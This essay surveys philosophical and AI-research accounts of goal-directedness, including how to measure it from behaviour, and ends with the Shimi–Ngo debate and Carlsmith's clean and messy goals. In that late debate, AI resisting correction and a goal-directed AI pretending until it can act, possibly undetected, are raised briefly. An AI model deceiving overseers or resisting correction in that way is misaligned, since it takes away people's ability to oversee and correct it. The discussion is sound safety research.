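By the same definitions, a falcon is goal-directed because it heads for nearby prey from wherever it starts in a grassy field, and adjusts its flight if the prey moves or something gets in the way. It doesn't matter that the falcon has a brain while the missile has circuits. The definitions also cover systems that maintain a condition, such as the human body, which keeps its temperature at about 37°C.

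Nagel gave a more formal version for systems of this last kind. He described a system by the states of its parts and considered a change in one part that would take the system out of its goal state *G* if the other parts stayed the same. The system is "directively organised" towards *G* if the other parts change in a way that restores *G* or moves the system back towards it. For example, a resting body might produce and lose heat at 100 watts, so its temperature is steady. A cold wind raises the loss to 150 watts. If shivering then raises production to 130 watts and narrower blood vessels reduce the loss to 130, the temperature is steady again. A system that can offset a wider range of such changes is more strongly directed.

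### Pendulums and marbles

A pendulum comes to rest at its lowest point wherever one releases it, and it eventually returns there if someone pushes it. It therefore seems to be plastic and persistent with respect to hanging straight down, although hardly anyone would say that this is its goal. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) uses the similar case of a marble that rolls down the side of a bowl and stops at the bottom.

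Sommerhoff and Nagel dealt with such cases by adding a requirement they called **orthogonality**. Their definitions differ, but in both, the condition that elicits a response must not determine the response in an inevitable, law-like way. The force that pulls a pendulum back along its path is *mg* sin θ, where *m* is the pendulum's mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the pendulum's angle from the vertical, so setting the angle also sets the force. In a missile, by contrast, a heat source to the left could be paired with any rudder position. If an engineer crossed two wires, the missile would turn away from the aircraft. Sommerhoff's own example was a chicken pecking at a grain. We can imagine a fake chicken that doesn't respond to the grain, or one that always pecks to the left of it, so the grain's position does not by itself determine where the peck lands.

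Okasha calls this requirement "somewhat obscure", and it is hard to make precise. Once the missile's wiring is fixed, the rudder follows the heat sensor as strictly as the force on the pendulum follows the angle. The rudder could respond differently only if the missile were wired differently, and we would then have to explain why a rewired missile is a fair comparison but a pendulum in different gravity is not.

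Another way to exclude the pendulum is to consider energy. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted behaviour as purposeful only if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and a pendulum gets its energy from whoever lifts or pushes it. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, interprets a goal as a "far-from-equilibrium attractor". An attractor is a state, or a pattern of states, that a system moves towards from many starting points. The pendulum's resting point is an attractor, but it is also an equilibrium, so the pendulum can stay there without using energy. A human body in a cold room, by contrast, has to keep using energy to stay at 37°C. Heylighen's definition therefore excludes the pendulum and the marble, but it may still include too much, since a candle flame also burns fuel to maintain itself and regains its shape after a light puff of air.

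### The cat at the mousehole

In the simplest system-property theories, an observer attributes a goal to a type of system after watching such systems reach it by various routes. Tugby reports that the philosopher Lowell Nissen called these "trial and success" theories, because they leave out behaviour directed at goals that the system never reaches. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole while nothing comes out. The cat is trying to catch a mouse, but there is no successful hunt in which to observe plasticity or persistence. The torpedo with *k* = 2.5 raises the same problem for these theories, because it responds to its target at every step but would miss in every trial.

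Scheffler pointed out that if Braithwaite had dropped the requirement that the system actually succeed, it would have been unclear which goal the system had. For example, a cat's crouching by a hole is consistent with waiting for either a mouse or a bird. System-property theorists can't settle the question by saying that the cat *intends* to catch a mouse, because they want to explain goals without relying on intentions or other notions that already involve a goal.

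A more promising answer is to consider what the cat would do in other circumstances. Tugby states the proposal roughly like this:

A cat's crouching is directed towards catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared, adapting its behaviour as necessary.

This analysis is counterfactual because it defines the goal by what would happen in a situation that may never occur. It allows a cat to have a goal it never reaches, and it doesn't refer to intentions.

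### Counterexamples to the counterfactual analysis

Tugby's main argument is that this analysis fails in the same ways as attempts to define fragility and other dispositions by conditionals. Suppose that whenever a mouse appears, the cat's owner immediately offers the cat some salmon, which it prefers. The cat would not catch the mouse, so according to the analysis it was never trying to catch it, even though it was. Philosophers call this kind of interference a fink. The example has the same structure as the case of the table robot that loads a different table when a technician starts to test it. Nissen gave similar examples about goals years before the debate about dispositions began, including a person who wants to unlock a door but would give up if they saw an intimidating lock.

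David Lewis's remedy for finks was to consider only cases in which the object keeps the internal property responsible for its disposition long enough to respond. For the cat, the condition becomes that it would catch a mouse if one appeared *and* the cat kept certain psychological and physical properties long enough. The salmon no longer matters, because it changes the cat's psychology. But this remedy brings the cat's internal states into a theory that began by ignoring them. It also requires a way to specify the right states without calling them "the goal of catching a mouse". Another response is to accept that goals can be brief. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat goals as transient attractors in an animal's interaction with its surroundings. On such a view, one could say that the cat had one goal until the salmon appeared and another afterwards.

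Lewis's remedy does not help when something outside the system interferes without changing it. Boron rods can absorb radiation in a pile of uranium and prevent a chain reaction, but the uranium is still disposed to produce one. Philosophers call such interference an antidote. Tugby gives an equivalent example for goals, in which a bird of prey hunts animals whose unusual shadows disorientate it. The bird hunts in order to kill, but it would fail even if it kept all its internal properties.

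The conditional can also be true when the goal is absent. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that makes an irritating noise when struck, so that someone nearby comes and tears it apart. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, Scheffler's cat is crouching to catch a mouse but would also pursue a bowl of cream if one appeared, so the counterfactual analysis implies that it has the goal of getting cream.

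Adding "provided that there are no obstacles" to exclude all such interference raises the problem of defining "obstacle". Listing every obstacle is impossible, because there may be indefinitely many. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the analysis amounts to the claim that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it, which is true of every system and every outcome.

Tugby considers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's proposal about dispositions more promising, although it too has critics. On their account, an object has a disposition if it would respond in a *suitable proportion* of the relevant cases. A cat that would catch the mouse in most situations therefore has the goal of catching it, even if salmon or odd shadows occasionally stop it. The badly adjusted torpedo would still lack the goal of hitting its target, because it misses every time. Anyone applying the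 proposal also has to choose the range of situations and decide what proportion is enough, as does anyone who wants to quantify goal-directedness.

These counterexamples show that it is difficult to *define* having a goal by what a system would do. They are less of a problem for someone who uses such tests as evidence. An engineer who blocks the corridors one after another and sees a robot find its way round each time learns something about the robot, even if no general formula connects the result to a goal. The engineer can also describe the result without the word "goal", by stating which corridors were blocked and how often the robot arrived.

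### Goal-directedness as a power

Because of these difficulties, Tugby suggests reversing the order of explanation. Many philosophers now think that dispositions, or powers, are real features of things and make the conditionals true. A glass would break if struck *because* it is fragile. Tugby likewise proposes that goal-directedness is a power of certain complex systems. This power is plastic because it can operate from different starting positions and in different environments, and persistent because the system can exercise it despite various obstacles.

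On this view, a system can easily have a goal it never reaches, because a power can exist without its result. Uranium surrounded by boron rods still has the power to produce a chain reaction, and the cat at the empty hole can still have the power to catch mice. Tugby describes three views of how a power can be directed at something that never happens. This directedness could resemble the way a thought can be about something that doesn't exist, consist in a relation between properties, or be a basic state of being directed at an end. He doesn't choose between them here.

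Nagel and the others wanted to explain goals in terms that don't already involve a goal, and Tugby has to give up that aim. It is also unclear how plastic and persistent a power must be to count as goal-directed. If very little is enough, most or even all powers will count, including the fragility of a glass.

The proposal probably doesn't solve the problem of the cream either. Tugby says that a system's powers can determine which goal it has even when it doesn't reach that goal. But the crouching cat presumably has both the power to catch mice and the power to get cream. One would have to say which power it is exercising, and the crouching alone does not show this. The simple answer on a representational account is that the cat has a mouse in mind. Tugby objects to this approach because simple goal-directed systems do not seem to have internal representations.

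### Implicit and explicit goals

Tugby also leaves open whether his account can cover goals that are impossible to achieve. For example, an inventor may spend years trying to build a machine that runs forever without any source of energy. No one can have the power to do this, but it is still the inventor's goal.

In 2012, the philosopher Michael Trestman distinguished explicit goal-directedness, which involves a representation of the goal state, from implicit goal-directedness, which is purely a matter of causes and their effects over time. In the implicit kind, the system's behaviour converges on a result under varied conditions, a pattern Trestman calls "coherent dynamical convergence". He describes a result as robust when it is hard to disrupt or prevent, and says that something buffers a result if it makes that result more robust, as antifreeze protects a car's cooling system against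 cold weather.

A system can have both an explicitly represented goal and a goal implicit in its dispositions, and the two may be the same or different. Suppose a visitor wants to reach the laboratory, but her map wrongly places it where the storeroom is. She finds her way round every blocked corridor and arrives at the storeroom. Her explicit goal is the laboratory, but until she notices the mistake, her behaviour converges on the storeroom.

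Trestman thinks that a system probably can't have a goal that the laws of nature rule out unless it represents that goal. An inventor's attempts to build an impossible machine wouldn't produce a working one under any conditions, so a pattern of convergence can't identify the machine as the goal, though a drawing or a thought can. This problem doesn't arise for goals that are merely out of reach. A salmon whose home stream has dried up won't reach it, but might have if the stream still had water.

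AI researchers sometimes use "implicit goal-directedness" only for agents that represent no goal, as LessWrong's *goal directedness* does, but in Trestman's sense a system that represents its goal can also be implicitly goal-directed.

Trestman separates both kinds of goal from evolutionary function, the effect for which natural selection favoured a trait. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial lights can show that the movement keeps the light around the plankton roughly constant, which Wright took to be the movement's goal. Its function is something else that correlates with the light level. Wright thought this was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is probably avoiding predators. If someone shone a lamp into the water, the plankton would presumably follow the light even where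 this exposed them to more predators.

### What biologists mean by a goal

According to Okasha, biologists use the word "goal" in at least three senses, and mixing up these senses can cause disagreements about whether an animal has a goal.

In the debate that included Nagel and Sommerhoff, an insect that flies towards light counts as goal-directed. Researchers who study animal minds use the same insect as an example of behaviour that is *not* goal-directed, because they reserve the term for behaviour that comes from something like a belief and a desire. They look for such behaviour in animals such as scrub jays, which delay hiding their food if other birds are watching. Some also run experiments, such as testing whether a rat stops pressing a lever when it no longer wants the reward.

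Evolutionary biologists often write as if every organism had the goal of surviving and reproducing. They might say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because the bees "want" the queen's offspring to be reared instead. This is a metaphor for the behaviour's evolutionary function, and Okasha thinks the bee wants nothing. The metaphor works only if an organism's traits serve a common purpose. An ant infected with a liver fluke, a parasitic worm, climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. This helps the fluke complete its life cycle but doesn't help the ant survive.

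The first two uses correspond roughly to the dispositional and representational accounts, and the hunting spider *Portia* shows how an animal can have a goal on one account but not the other. It makes detours around obstacles to reach its prey, even when this means losing sight of the prey. Okasha reports experiments that found no planning, although the spider seems to scan the ground and plan a route beforehand. It chooses its direction at each moment by a rule of thumb that depends on whether it sees horizontal lines. Because it reaches its prey by varied routes, it has a goal on the dispositional account, but the rule, like the table robot's instructions, works without representing the destination.

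Okasha doubts that behaviour alone can define goal-directedness. Nagel and others grouped together processes that work in very different ways, such as a tadpole's development, a salmon's migration and a person's writing of an article. People may group these together only because humans tend to see purposes everywhere. People also often act for a goal without much persistence, losing interest, changing their minds or giving up. Okasha thinks such behaviour counts as goal-directed because it comes from a representation of the goal, not because it resembles the body's control of its temperature. If all goal-directed processes have something in common, he thinks the most promising candidate is an inner representation that helps to cause the process. The representation need not be conscious, but for the tadpole to qualify, something like its genes would have to represent the adult frog, which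 is a controversial idea.

The biologist Ernst Mayr had made a similar proposal, that an evolved program inside the organism encodes the goal. Nagel objected to it, pointing out that people recognise goal-directed behaviour without seeing any program. Okasha replies that this confuses how people recognise goal-directedness with what it is. He is right that these are different questions, but his reply doesn't show that goal-directedness must be something internal.

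Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, argue for distinguishing being goal-directed from having a goal. They want to describe the behaviour first and leave its mechanism to experiments. For example, a bird that builds a complex nest might follow simple rules or rely on memory and learning. If a definition counted only one of these as goal-directed, philosophers would be answering in advance a question that biologists should investigate.

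Hill and colleagues propose to identify goal-directed activity partly by its mistakes. Blood clotting is directed at stopping blood loss, and it goes wrong when a clot forms too late or blocks a healthy artery. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury reliably exposes them to. They have no receptor for injuries themselves. The proposal allows for failure without a representation of the goal, but it requires a standard of success, which Hill and colleagues take from what organisms need to survive. A delivery robot has no such needs, so whether arriving at the old laboratory is a mistake depends on which goal one has already given it.

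## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour alone

Counting how often a robot gets past blocked corridors gives a rough measure of how strongly it is directed at the laboratory. Comparing systems and possible goals requires a more general method. Several researchers have based one on an idea from Dennett, the philosopher who reported the remark about the chess program's queen.

When a system is too complicated to predict from its physical parts or its design, we can take the **intentional stance** and treat it as if it had beliefs and goals, then work out what it would do. On Dennett's view, we are justified in attributing a goal to a system to the extent that this helps us predict it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. From this description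 we can get an idea of how bears might react to a changing climate, whatever goes on in their heads.

Attributing the goal of reaching the laboratory to the map robot lets an observer predict its arrival without working out each turn. The same attribution works for the table robot until a crate blocks its way. After that, knowing about the table helps the observer predict what it will do. The intentional stance also accounts for failure better than theories that require success. Attributing the goal of catching a mouse to the cat helps predict that it will stay at the mousehole, even if no mouse comes out.

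### A utility function for every behaviour

To make such predictions exact, researchers usually describe a goal with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A system that maximises expected utility chooses the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probabilities.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that *any* behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to the system's actual history and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates this with a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its utility function could return 1 whenever the creature does what it actually does in that situation. Because this function covers every situation, observing the creature under new conditions can't refute it. Nobody could use it to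 predict the next twitch either, because they would need to know what the creature does before writing the function down.

Shah criticised the argument that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent, meaning roughly that they will act like consistent maximisers of expected utility. He reasoned that if all behaviour fits some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, then fitting one does not make a system goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, calls this reasoning technically sound but argues that it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) also broadly agrees with Shah, but argues that the issue is more complex than he suggests.

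Shah's claim is compatible with the well-known representation theorems of decision theory, though they seem to conflict, because the two differ in what the utility function may depend on. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes these theorems, which state that some objective rationalises a system's behaviour if and only if the behaviour satisfies certain axioms, so no objective rationalises behaviour that violates them. Suppose someone always chooses an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry and a cherry over an apple. A utility function that gives each fruit a number can't fit these choices, because the apple's number would have to be higher than itself. A utility function that rates whole histories can fit them by giving the highest number to the history in which the person made exactly these choices.

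A useful measure therefore has to restrict the utility functions it considers. One way is to penalise complicated ones, since a function that lists everything a system does is about as long as the list itself. Laurent Orseau and colleagues took this approach in 2018, according to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). They gave simpler utility functions a higher prior probability and then calculated how likely an observed system was to be an agent rather than "just a device".

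### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues chose a different restriction, which they illustrate with a mouse in a small grid. The mouse starts in the middle, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. It observes where the cheese is, then moves left or right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and let the utility function U be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. How well does the hypothesis that the mouse is pursuing U predict its moves?

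MacDermott and colleagues allow for every level of competence, because a single wrong turn would refute the hypothesis that the mouse always goes to the cheese. For each average utility the mouse could attain, they take the maximum-entropy policy, which is the most random policy that attains it. In a single choice like this one, such a policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility). The number β measures how reliably the mouse pursues U. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect pursuit.

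**Maximum entropy goal-directedness**, or MEG, is the predictive accuracy of the best of these policies, minus the accuracy of a uniform guess:

MEG_U(π) = max over π* in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D given Pa_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| π | The system's actual policy | Towards the cheese with probability 0.8 |
| D | A decision (Σ_D adds up all the decisions) | One move, left or right |
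| Pa_D | What the decision directly depends on | The side the cheese is on |
| Π_U | The maximum entropy policies for U | Towards the cheese with some fixed probability |
| π* | One policy from Π_U, used as a prediction | The best one also has probability 0.8 |
| n_D | The number of options | 2 |
| E_π | The average over what happens when the system follows π | 80% right turns and 20% wrong turns |

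With β = log 2, the predicted probability of heading for the cheese is 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8, which matches the mouse's behaviour. The average log probability of its moves is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. A uniform guess gives log ½, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Any other prediction scores lower, which is why the formula takes a maximum. Predicting 0.9, for example, would score only 0.15.

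| Probability of heading for the cheese | Average log probability under the best prediction | MEG, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score as one that always finds it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative when a policy does worse than random. Doubling U doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same prediction.

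The score measures evidence. Over ten independent choices, the mouse with probability 0.8 would accumulate about 1.9 nats, so its record would typically be about seven times as likely under the cheese hypothesis as under coin-flipping. A longer task has a higher maximum score because it offers more opportunities to collect evidence.

### What blocks the trivial result

The comparison with a uniform guess ensures that random behaviour scores zero. It also gives a score of zero to the hypothesis that the system is indifferent to everything, which is compatible with any behaviour. If all outcomes have the same utility, the most random policy is a uniform guess, so this hypothesis predicts behaviour no better than guessing uniformly.

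However, this comparison doesn't exclude utility functions like Shah's. Suppose a mouse always turns left, wherever the cheese is. A utility function that rewards turning left predicts every move and scores 0.69, the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues exclude such functions by making utility depend only on chosen target variables, which leave out the system's own actions. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, this mouse scores zero, because it gets the cheese half the time.

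The choice of target variables matters because actions can be inferred from outcomes. If the targets include the cheese's position as well as whether the mouse gets it, together they determine which way the mouse went, so a utility function over them can again reward left turns. For a similar reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. Any fixed rule for choosing each word would get the maximum score.

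When a system's goal is unknown, researchers can calculate the score across a class of utility functions and take the highest. MacDermott and colleagues tested both the known-goal and unknown-goal versions on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent had to get from the top left corner to the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. As they made the agent act at random more often, both scores fell towards zero. They then kept the agent optimal but enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true goal fell because more policies do well on an easier task. The score for an unknown goal stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the highest score came from a narrower goal than the one the researchers had set.

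### A planner and a table with the same score

Suppose engineers build two mechanical mice. The first represents the cheese's position, predicts where each move would take it and chooses the move that reaches the cheese. The second uses a two-line table that maps cheese on the left to going left and cheese on the right to going right. Each has a faulty motor that reverses one move in five, so both head for the cheese with probability 0.8. They must get the same score, 0.19, because the formula contains only the policy and its effects on the world.

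MEG therefore measures goal-directedness in the dispositional sense. It can distinguish a planner from a table only when their policies differ, as the map robot's and the table robot's do when a crate blocks a corridor.

The score also depends on which situations the system encounters. Two robots' tables could differ only in the line for the entrance. If that line sends one robot into corridors where its other instructions lead to the laboratory, and the other into a wing where its turns are haphazard, two almost identical policies get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that methods for looking inside a system might avoid this problem, but in 2024 they considered such methods too undeveloped to replace behavioural ones.

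### Experiments that identify a goal

We can know that some goal explains a system's behaviour well without knowing which goal does. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies how far experiments can determine which goal does. Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behaviour to infer its reward function, which assigns a reward to each state the agent can be in.

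Some uncertainty about an agent's rewards remains however much of its behaviour we observe. We can never rule out that every state has the same reward, because an indifferent agent may do anything. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, also leaves the agent's choices unchanged, though Amin and Singh regard this ambiguity as harmless, like counting money in cents instead of dollars.

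More experiments can remove the remaining ambiguity about what an agent values. In one example, an agent in a maze takes the shortest path to a place *x* from wherever it starts. It may value only *x*, or it may also value another place *y*, but less. Observing it in this maze alone can't show which. When the experimenter moves the walls so that *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, the agent goes to *y*, which shows that it also values *y*.

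An experimenter who can change the effects of actions at will can measure how much an agent values each state in two stages. In the first, the experimenter repeatedly offers the agent a choice between two states, with many pairs in each experiment, to find the best and worst states. In the second, the agent chooses between staying in some other state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. If that happens when the gamble has a 30% chance of the best state, the other state is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each experiment can halve the remaining uncertainty about all the states at once, so about twenty experiments are enough to measure 100 states to within 0.01.

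Amin and Singh admit that no one has such control in practice. They also tested a case where the experimenter could only add walls to a 10 by 10 maze, in which one square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the others nothing. Even the best method that used a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5, which illustrates how important it is to vary the conditions.

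The procedure assumes that the agent keeps the same reward function throughout and acts optimally in every environment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* calls these assumptions strong. For example, when the table robot stops at a crate, an experimenter who assumes it is acting optimally has to conclude, wrongly, that it is indifferent or that it prefers standing in front of crates.

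### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

Knowing a system's goal exactly is not always enough to predict its choices, because they also depend on its beliefs. Bellot and colleagues examine an AI that chooses between two treatments to help as many patients as possible. They assume that it maximises expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where people have observed it. They ask what it would choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level.

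Among the original patients, the first treatment works for 40% and the second for 60%, so the AI prefers the second. But only 40% of them naturally have the blood pressure that the drug produces. In this group, the first treatment works for half and the second for everyone. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure changed, and the AI might believe anything about them. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that fit all the observations but favour different treatments:

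| Patients helped if everyone takes the drug | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| According to one possible model | 20% | 80% |
| According to another | 80% | 40% |

The AI's behaviour so far is compatible with either model. More generally, it could believe that the first treatment would help anywhere from 20% to 80% of these patients, and that the second would help from 40% to 100%. These ranges overlap, so an observer can't rule out either treatment as the AI's choice.

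Bellot and colleagues prove that, for changes of this kind, an observer can rule out a decision exactly when its best case is worse than the worst case of some alternative. Ruling out a decision is easier if the new condition was already common. Suppose 90% of the original patients had the relevant blood pressure. Suppose also that 30% of all the original patients had it and would be helped by the first treatment, while 80% had it and would be helped by the second. Under the drug, the first treatment could then help at most 40% of patients and the second would help at least 80%, so the AI would not choose the first. Observations from several environments narrow the ranges further.

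If the AI learns only that something has changed, not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing. The same is true if it pursues a substitute for the patients' health and the observer doesn't know how closely the two are related.

Amin and Singh treat the agent's beliefs as correct and its goal as unknown, while Bellot and colleagues mostly treat its goal as known and its beliefs as unknown. An observer of a real system may have to infer both from the same behaviour. A surprising choice could then come from an unexpected goal or from a mistaken belief about how to achieve the expected one.

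### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that neither behaviour nor internal states provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. They begin with a mouse in a grid that has no cheese. No strategy leads to cheese, so wandering at random is as optimal as any other. They conclude that a definition based on optimal behaviour would count every agent as goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. MEG gives the mouse a score of zero, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score possible in this grid, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal.

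That is correct, but it is an objection only if one reads the score as the strength of a desire. As a measure of evidence, the score should be zero, because nothing the mouse does in a grid without cheese could show whether it wants cheese.

The problem of granularity, such as whether a mouse wants cheese or relief from hunger, is more serious. The agent that seemed to want only the nearest goal squares is an example. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that when a system's actions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. If a mouse's moves affect its hunger only by determining whether it gets the cheese, the mouse must score at least as high for getting cheese as for relieving hunger. An experimenter could distinguish the two goals by feeding the mouse beforehand, but only if they had already thought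 of both.

Goal-directedness is also harder to measure when systems respond to each other. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell. Modelling each mouse's reasoning about the other quickly requires too much computation. This limits what researchers can measure in practice, but the mice may still be goal-directed.

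Rajcic and Søgaard argue against internal methods on the grounds that systems with very different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, and that a goal need not be wholly inside the system. A mouse, for example, might find cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, but grant that the classifiers may have been unsuitable.

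This experiment is weak evidence about goals. The networks only sorted points into categories, so they had no goal on either the representational or the dispositional account. The classifiers also took raw weights as input, whereas researchers who look for goals in networks often use a **probe**, a small model trained to extract a given piece of information from the activations. A failure to decode weights doesn't imply that probes will fail.

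Their most general argument starts from Dennett. If several attributions of goals to the same system can each predict it well in their own contexts, a score describes how well the system fits a particular model, not a property of the system alone. This establishes that nobody can assign a system a degree of goal-directedness without first choosing the possible goals, the variables and the environments. But a measurement that depends on such choices can still be objective. A car's fuel consumption depends on the route and speed of the test, yet anyone who repeats the test should get about the same figure. Similarly, everyone who accepts the description of the mouse and its utility function will calculate 0.19 nats.

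Rajcic and Søgaard do not consider the measures "fundamentally misguided", but they ask researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only where these hold. Doing so matters most when a score is low because, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, a system may get a misleadingly low score if it is strongly directed at an outcome that nobody thought to include. A low score for the goals tested is therefore not evidence that the system has no others.

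## Whether a goal causes behaviour or summarises it

The mechanical mouse that plans and the one that follows a table get the same MEG score, because the score doesn't capture how each mouse chooses its moves. Someone who thinks of a goal as a *cause* of behaviour will consider this an omission, while someone who thinks of a goal as a *summary* of behaviour will not.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* compares this with two kinds of simple computing machine. A deterministic machine has one possible next state for each symbol it reads, while a nondeterministic machine may have several. A deterministic machine can emulate a nondeterministic one by keeping track of every state the other could be in. The emulating machine's behaviour is then nondeterministic, though its mechanism is deterministic. Both descriptions are true, so there is no need to choose between them.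 The choice is more contentious with goals, because people use goals to explain what a system does.

### Shimi's argument and Ngo's reply

The AI safety researcher Adam Shimi argued that goal-directedness is a property of behaviour, not of internal structure. He reasoned that researchers want to know how goal-directed an AI is because this should help them predict whether it will be safe and whether it can compete with other systems. Both depend only on what the AI does. If two systems always behaved in the same way, a difference in their goal-directedness would not help with either prediction. Shimi concluded that two such systems must be equally goal-directed, even if one is a giant lookup table.

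Shimi defines goal-directedness by a system's behaviour but still counts its internal structure as evidence. Nobody can observe a system's behaviour in every possible situation, so engineers usually have to study the source code or the network to work out what it would do.

Richard Ngo replied by comparing goal-directedness with anger. Knowing that people are angry helps us predict whether they are safe to be around. Yet two equally angry people may not be equally dangerous, perhaps because one is tired and goes to bed instead of starting a fight. An internal state can therefore be useful for prediction without determining the outcome. Ngo also expected a behavioural definition of anger to leave out much of what anger is. For example, angry people often imagine punching someone, and people who are not angry can pretend to be.

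Shimi conceded that his argument from prediction probably failed. He still wanted to call two systems equally goal-directed if they would behave identically in *every* situation. If someone pretending to be angry would always act exactly as an angry person would, the pretence makes no difference to a bystander who only wants to avoid being punched.

Ngo answered that nobody will ever meet such a pair. He couldn't see how two generally intelligent systems could always behave alike without thinking in basically the same way, unless one of them was an infinite lookup table. He compared Shimi's approach to rejecting the ordinary idea of length because an engine and a door handle would have the same length at the speed of light, even though an engineer needs that idea to build a rocket. The delivery robot supports Ngo's practical point, since it needed 21 billion lines for a building with only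 20 junctions.

Ngo gave the more realistic example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It searches through possible continuations and chooses moves that do well in many of them. One of its components, a network that evaluates positions, also plays very well without this search. Ngo thought it would be difficult to tell the two apart from their moves, but that knowing which one searches helps predict how each will play in new positions. Shimi could accept this, because here the internal structure is useful for predicting behaviour.

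Another commenter objected to Shimi's argument that although goals cause behaviour, and behaviour is what makes an AI safe or dangerous, it doesn't follow that goals can be defined by behaviour. Similarly, whether cars skid may depend only on whether the road is wet, but we can't define rain as whatever makes cars skid, because a burst pipe can also wet the road. Shimi accepted this criticism too.

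He restated his position in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, where he denied being a behaviourist, someone who refuses to attribute mental states at all. He preferred Dennett's intentional stance, which attributes beliefs and desires. He argued that people care about goal-directedness because they worry about certain behaviours, such as resisting correction, and that even a structural definition would have to pick out structures that produce them. He said researchers should try another approach if nobody could describe this range of behaviours precisely.

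A reader asked about deception, since a goal-directed system might temporarily adopt any behaviour it was capable of. Shimi replied that the system would eventually have to act towards its goal to achieve it, but he was not sure that anyone could detect the deception. His definition covers this case because a system's complete behaviour includes what it would do once it stopped pretending, but an observer who has seen only the pretence needs other evidence.

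By this point, Shimi and Ngo agreed that researchers have to look inside systems to predict their behaviour, but they still disagreed about whether to define goal-directedness in terms of what researchers find there.

### Clean and messy goals

A system may not contain a distinct goal. In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* (2023), Carlsmith describes a cleanly goal-directed AI as having a goal slot and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. The engine includes a model of the world and the ability to work out how to achieve a goal. In a messy system, goal pursuit emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, each triggered by particular situations. This makes it hard to tell which parts are final goals and which are beliefs, abilities or means to other goals.

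Carlsmith admits he doesn't find the distinction fully clear. Even the most clear-cut planner consists of small computations that have no goals individually, so whether a goal causes the planner's behaviour or summarises it can depend on how closely one looks. He also treats the difference as a matter of degree and places humans somewhere in the middle.

People can take on a task they have never done before, reason about how to do it, and often do a decent job on the first try. But they also act with little or no such reasoning. You may not want a cookie until you walk past the jar and notice that you are already reaching into it. Financial traders rely heavily on instinct, and someone who believes that honesty is the best policy may never calculate when a lie would serve their purposes better.

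Heuristics of this kind can be an advantage. A trader with good instincts for the bond market often does better than one who has to reason about every trade, although the same instincts might fail in cryptocurrency trading. Explicit reasoning is most useful when conditions vary widely, while heuristics are faster in familiar ones. Carlsmith therefore thinks even AIs somewhat more capable than humans will plausibly remain messy to some extent.

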